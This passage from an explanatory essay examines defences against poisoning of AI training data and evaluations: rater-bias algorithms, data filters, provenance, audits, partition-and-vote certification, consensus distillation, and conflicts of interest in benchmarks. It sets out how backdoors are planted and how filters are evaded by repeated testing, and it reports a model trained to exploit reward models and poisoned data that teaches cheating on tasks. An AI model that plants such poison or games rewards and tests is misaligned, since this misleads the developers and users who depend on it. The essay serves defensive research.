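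rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, without labels showing who belongs to which camp. If one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term accounts for the ratings and the note's quality score stays low. X displays a note as helpful if its quality score passes a threshold.

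As a simplified example, let viewpoints be +1 or −1 and ignore the first two terms. Suppose 90 people from the first camp all rate a note helpful (1) and 10 from the second all rate it unhelpful (0). The best fit gives the note a quality of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. A second note, which 60% of each camp finds helpful, gets a quality of 0.6 and a slant of 0. The second note therefore has the higher quality score, even though 90% of raters found the first one helpful.

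An attacker who adds ten fakes to the first camp achieves nothing, since that camp already supports the note. But if the ten fakes have passed as members of the second camp by voting with it on other notes, half of that camp seems to like the note, and the note's quality rises to 0.75. A plain average would have risen only from 90% to 91%. The method therefore makes crude attacks useless but gives a well-disguised minority in the smaller camp a lot of power.

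In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the Community Notes algorithm on simulated raters and found that 5% to 20% of them, acting strategically, could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing. Blocking a note is presumably easier than promoting one, because the attacker only has to make it look divisive.

A developer could score answers in a preference dataset the same way, but this would help only against poison that at least one group of annotators dislikes. Annotators of every political view might approve of a clear, well-written answer that also recommends the attacker's software. The formula would also reduce the influence of honest preferences that only one group holds, and a developer may want to keep those preferences.

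### Filters on training data

Filters for training data can use the same mathematics to remove the examples that stand out most, whereas Mehta's method flags the users who contribute least. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tested such a filter on an image-recognition model's internal representations of its training images. Poisoned images with a given label share a trigger that the clean images lack, so they tend to stand out along the first component. Removing the images that stood out most and retraining the model largely eliminated the backdoors. In these tests, however, the attacker had poisoned 5% or 10% of the images with the target label, a far higher share than in the pretraining experiments where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

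Wrongly flagging data does much less harm than wrongly flagging people. A filter that wrongly deleted 1% of the 3.15 billion web documents in the Dolma 3 mix would remove about 31 million, which would matter little to the developer. The share of poison that the filter catches matters more. If it removes 90% and an attacker needs 250 documents to survive, the attacker has to plant 2,500, ten times as many as without the filter. That may or may not be enough to prevent the attack. But several studies, including *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026), have found that some harmful data passes screening altogether.

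Provenance checks examine where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. The cryptographic hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended detect changes, though with many false alarms, and can't show whether the original image was poisoned. For web text, a developer could compare successive snapshots of a page and hold back recently added passages, which would give moderators time to remove a planted comment. This wouldn't help with abandoned sites that have no moderators.

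Provenance records also help after an attack. When someone finds poison in one dataset, a family tree of datasets like the one Li, Shang and colleagues built shows which others may have inherited it.

### Audits of finished models

An auditor checking a model for a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger appears in one in 10,000 ordinary requests, the auditor needs to test about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor would then have to notice that the answer to that request was wrong. A trigger chosen to be rare might never come up during the audit.

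Auditors can do better with access to the model's internals and training data. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal features. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. Only one team lacked this access, so the result is weak evidence that access made the difference, but it fits with the difficulty of guessing triggers. The planted behaviour was easier to find than a backdoor because it didn't depend on a secret cue.

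### What developers could learn from each other

Developers who use the same source could compare their models. Suppose that five of ten models were trained on a certain dataset, and that only those five share a strange behaviour. If the behaviour had appeared in five models for unrelated reasons, those five would match the dataset's users by chance only once in 252 times, because there are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten. The match would therefore be a good reason to inspect the dataset.

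The base-rate problem returns if the developers compare many behaviours. Among 1,000 quirks that each occur in five of the ten models, about four would match by luck. The models that use an open dataset may also be alike in other ways, for example by being smaller. Differences in how developers processed the data could help narrow down the cause. If a false claim appears only in models whose developers kept web comments in the training text, the poison probably came from a comment section.

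The investigation of "vegetative electron microscopy" was an informal version of this method, and it worked because the researchers already had a suspicious phrase to test. Comparing models won't reveal a backdoor if nobody knows what to ask them. The method also requires developers to share what they trained on, which most companies keep secret, though a trusted third party could hold the records and reveal only the matches.

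Developers could also share their filters, but a filter that everyone uses becomes a shared signal itself. Suppose four developers each have a filter that catches a certain poisoned document 90% of the time. The table compares four filters that fail independently with one that all four developers use.

| | Four separate filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer takes in the poison | 34% | 10% |
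| All four take it in | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Sharing the filter doesn't change the average number of developers affected, but it makes a failure at all four about 1,000 times as likely. If the developers pooled their efforts and built a filter that caught 97%, the average would drop to 0.12, but the chance that all four fail would still be 3%.

Attackers can also test poisoned documents against a public filter before releasing them. If each new version of a document has a 10% chance of getting through, an attacker has a 90% chance of finding one that works within 22 attempts, and that version will get past every developer who uses the filter. The filter may also inherit faults from its training data, as Dolma 3's quality classifier could have from OpenHermes-2.5. Developers could reduce both risks by sharing examples of poison they have found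 and each training a private filter on them, although false examples in the shared collection could cause errors in all of the filters.

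## Whether using more varied sources limits the damage

Besides using private filters, developers could vary their data to avoid failing together. A developer can draw on several sources and cap how much it takes from each, which should leave fewer poisoned items in its training data. Different developers can use different sources or filters, so that one attack reaches fewer models. People who judge models can use several benchmarks and groups of raters, so that they notice sooner when one benchmark or group gives a distorted result.

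### Pooling sources or keeping them apart

When a developer trains on a wider mix of sources, this can undo the benefit of developers using different sources from one another. Suppose there are four sources, an attacker has an independent 2% chance of poisoning each one in a given year, and a poisoned source harms every model trained on it.

| | At least one of four developers harmed | All four harmed | Average number harmed |
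|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same source | 2% | 2% | 0.08 |
| Each uses a different source | 7.8% | 0.00002% | 0.08 |
| All use all four sources | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.31 |

Pooling does worst because every extra source gives the attacker another way in. This assumes that clean data from the other sources doesn't dilute the poison. Evidence that backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset, suggests this is true for backdoors. Pooling should help more against attacks that depend on the poisoned share of the data, such as those that teach a model a general preference without a trigger.

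Capping the amount of data taken from each source helps if it reduces the number of poisoned documents, as taking a small random sample of the source would. A cap on a source's share of the training data can be much weaker. One percent of the Dolma 3 mix is more than 31 million documents, so a one percent cap could let in all of a small source, including thousands of poisoned pages.

### Partition and vote

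The strongest formal guarantee against poisoning comes from training models on separate data and combining only their answers. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into parts, trained one model on each, and took the majority answer. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part using only the item itself, so adding a poisoned item doesn't change which part any other item goes to.

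Suppose the winning answer leads the runner-up by g votes. A poisoned item lands in one part, and at worst it gives the attacker full control of that part's model. The most damaging use of that model is to switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up. This takes one vote from the winner and gives one to its rival, so the gap shrinks by two. After r poisoned items the gap is at least g − 2r, which means that the answer can't change as long as

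r < g/2

If r is exactly g/2, the vote could end in a tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides.

For example, suppose 50 models classify a photo, and 33 vote for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 3 for other animals, so "cat" leads by a gap of 19. Nine poisoned images could at worst make the vote 24 to 23, which "cat" would still win, but a tenth could let "dog" win by one vote. The guarantee against nine poisoned images holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors that rely on poisoned training data. The gap must then be calculated from the votes on the input that contains the trigger.

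In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos, splitting the data into 50 parts gave a tolerance of nine poisoned images for the median test photo. The vote was right 70% of the time, and the individual models, each trained on about 1,000 photos, were right 56% of the time. The tolerance can never exceed half the number of parts, so a defender wants many parts. But models trained on less data make more mistakes and disagree more, which narrows the vote's winning margin. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the median tolerance to five. Handwritten digits are easier to learn, and 1,200 parts gave a tolerance of 448 with 96% accuracy.

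The trade-off is much milder if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels need splitting. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and was still 89% accurate. A developer who trusts the text of a preference dataset but not its annotators could try a similar method, though these tests used only images.

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn from data as efficiently as possible. Theory also supports recording which source each item came from. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020), if an attacker corrupts a fixed share of one pooled dataset, no method can be sure of approaching the best model,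 even with unlimited data. Learning remains possible if the data comes from separate, identified sources and the attacker corrupts fewer than half of them.

### Why voting is expensive for language models

Changing one word of a language model's answer can change every word after it, so Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, had their models vote on each token before generating the next. They split 50,000 examples of agents using software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

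Each request took 150 seconds on a single graphics chip instead of 0.3. Running all the copies at once would restore the speed but would take hundreds of chips instead of one. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times faster, but reduced the tolerance to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

The guarantee is much weaker for open-ended chat. Ghitu and Wicker split a preference dataset into 20 parts and tested voting with a Gemma model. Simple voting guaranteed an average of only 5.75 tokens against one poisoned pair and 0.25 tokens against nine. A more complex voting rule raised these averages to about 8.3 and 0.8.

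Voting also helped where the theorem gives no guarantee. To make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, so every part of the data contained poison. With 20 OLMo models voting, the attack worked on only 5.7% of prompts, compared with 48.9% for a single model. Perhaps models that each mention Tesla about half the time rarely do so at the same point in a sentence, so the majority votes for something else.

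All the voters started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining text would have reached every one of them. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would be far more expensive. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes, so a developer would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. If the models split Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens equally, each would get about 12 billion. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 600 million parameters, and a company is unlikely to replace its best model with a group of models that small.

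### Keeping what the sources agree on

An option that needs less computing power is to hold the vote only once, while preparing the training data. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, fine-tuned one teacher model on each source and used the teachers together to rewrite the training answers. The simplest version assigns each possible next token the lowest probability any teacher gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If one teacher gives "Eagle" a probability of 90% and another gives it 0.1%, its score before rescaling is 0.1%. They then trained a new student model on the rewritten answers, so only one model has to run afterwards.

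In one test, two sources taught a Qwen student model to end its answers with a joke. One source also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other a hidden preference for eagles, both passed on through number sequences. The student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points. In another test, up to three of four sources taught bad medical advice, and the student model gave such advice in at most 5% of its answers. Pooling the sources preserved more of the unwanted behaviour in both tests.

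Requiring unanimity also removes useful behaviour that one source lacks. When one of four sources didn't teach the joke, the teachers produced it in none of 128 answers. Accepting anything that three of the four sources supported raised that to 104. But the same rule let bad medical advice through in 36 of 80 answers when three sources taught it. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor could pose as several suppliers to fake agreement. They also built their sources themselves, so it is unclear whether real datasets for the same task would differ enough for this to work.

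### Making models fail on different cases

Several developers may have to use the same dataset because it is the only good one. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied whether a learner with a single dataset can produce k predictors that are each accurate and rarely all wrong about the same case. The predictors make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared these with k predictors that have independent datasets. If each of those gets a given case wrong with probability q, all k are wrong about it with probability q^k.

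Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can make up for missing data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of reliable borrowers with an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every predictor trained on it may reject the whole group, however many predictors there are. Reducing the 37% to 1% takes about 4,600 records. In general, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that all the predictors fail on such a case.

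More can be done about errors that come from random choices during training. The proof uses a property called *pointwise replicability*. Suppose two training runs make the same random choices but use different samples from the same population. The method has this property if their predictions for any given case differ with probability at most ρ. If q is below one half, k runs on one dataset with fresh random choices then satisfy

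chance that all k are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

This holds with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset.

A stable method can still produce varied predictors. If changing the data hardly ever changes the prediction, most errors must come from the method's random choices, and new choices give each predictor a new chance to be right. With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, the chance that four predictors are all wrong is at most 0.3^4, or 0.8%, for at least 90% of datasets. Four copies of one predictor would all be wrong 10% of the time.

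However, the amount of data such a method needs grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a larger dataset between the predictors, unless a developer needs replicability for other reasons.

The theory assumes an honest random sample and no attacker. Poison probably acts more like missing data than like an unlucky training run, because every model trained on the dataset receives it. Chance still matters somewhat, since the same poison had very different success rates across runs of one recipe in experiments by Hu and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues also note that if a shared pretrained model has a blind spot, repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't repair it.

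### When clean data helps the poison

Mixing sources can also make a failed attack succeed. Clarke and colleagues' model did not learn to answer Michael in German until they added clean data, and they found the same effect in several other settings. In one, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with an archaic name from an 1838 book. When Michael then asked about other things, the model sounded like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers. After they added 20,000 clean examples, in which other people asked for bird names and got ones still in use, that share rose to 71.9%.

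In a more worrying test, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on its tasks under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. These examples alone barely affected the trained model's behaviour elsewhere. But with four clean examples for every poisoned one, the share of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. In the cheating experiment, the figure was 9.7% with general instructions from Alpaca as the clean data and 6.0% with school mathematics problems. In the German and bird experiments, general instruction data had no effect on its own. A developer who buys the same kind of data from several suppliers may therefore be at greater risk than one who mixes unrelated kinds. A supplier's poisoned file could pass a test alone but create a backdoor once the developer combines it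 with a competitor's clean file.

The trigger could even be a quirk of the supplier's formatting. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such features before mixing but haven't tested this. They also worked with small models and didn't study pretraining, so it is uncertain how often the effect would occur in a large commercial dataset.

### Sources with a common ancestor

Sources with different names often contain much the same material. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examines seven of the largest open pretraining corpora, all drawn from Common Crawl, including FineWeb, RefinedWeb and DCLM's filtered set. Some corpora are also built from others. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that half of the unique documents in RedPajama came from C4, an older Common Crawl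 corpus.

Different filters still produce distinguishable corpora. The fingerprints study found that a program could tell fairly reliably which of the seven corpora a passage came from. But poison that looks like ordinary good writing may survive several filters. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that two independently built corpora, FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, had 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish text in common. Its method for building new corpora treats such overlap as a sign of quality. An attacker could exploit this, because a planted page that passed two teams' filters would look as if both teams had independently judged it to be good.

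Separate sources exist, especially for specialised material. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a corpus of German academic websites and reports that 88% of its documents had no match in the other German datasets it was compared with. But text written by AI models is a growing problem, because two suppliers who use the same model to write their answers may both pass on its faults. Draganov and colleagues showed that one model's answers can shift the behaviour of student models from several developers.

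### More judges

Using several AI models as judges gives less protection than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, in line with Kohli's figure of about two for nine. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. In samples of 100 pairs of answers, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

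Variety in the answers that people rate can matter more than the number of models that write them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 models. Preference data built from all 21 models' ordinary answers did little to teach a model traditional values, because hardly any of the answers expressed them. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values worked much better. But relying on one model would make it an attractive target, since its hidden faults could enter every comparison.

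Using several benchmarks can give an earlier warning if they have different authors and material. A dataset that raises one score a lot but barely changes similar scores deserves a closer look. Combining the results by mean win rate would also make one inflated score count for less. Neither method would reveal a backdoor that no benchmark triggers.

### What sharing does well

Shared resources attract more scrutiny. If each developer who uses a corpus has an independent 5% chance of noticing a fault, a single developer will probably miss it, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 developers will notice it. The advantage shrinks if everyone assumes that someone else has checked. A repair also reaches more people, as when Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to a popular download tool, but it can't remove poison from models that are already trained.

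Open corpora are also easier to compare. Li, Fang and colleagues trained models on four of them in the same way, found that RefinedWeb gave the best results, and used its basic filtering rules to build DCLM. Nobody could have made that comparison if each developer had kept its corpus secret. But reusing the rules meant that any weakness in them could spread to the new corpus.

### Private tests

Outsiders can't easily train on a private benchmark's questions or choose which of its answers to corrupt, but users have to trust whoever runs it. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that some companies both sell training data to AI developers and rank the resulting models. Such a company could favour its customers on purpose, or by accident if the same people write the training data and judge the answers.

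Bansal and Maini simulated the accidental kind with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two such companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 39.1% when Claude was. On a scale like Chatbot Arena's, that put it 7 points ahead of the other copy with GPT-4o as judge and 81 points behind with Claude. There was no neutral judge, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from each judge's bias. Bansal and Maini call for evaluators to disclose their financial ties and for separate organisations to handle training and evaluation.

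FrontierMath shows how hard such conflicts are to avoid, because good questions are expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see all but 50 of the solutions. OpenAI's scores may still be right, and Epoch AI discloses the arrangement. But Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, so outsiders had little chance of finding the many errors it corrected in June 2026. Owners of private benchmarks could show independent auditors the questions in confidence, and could publish old questions after replacing them.
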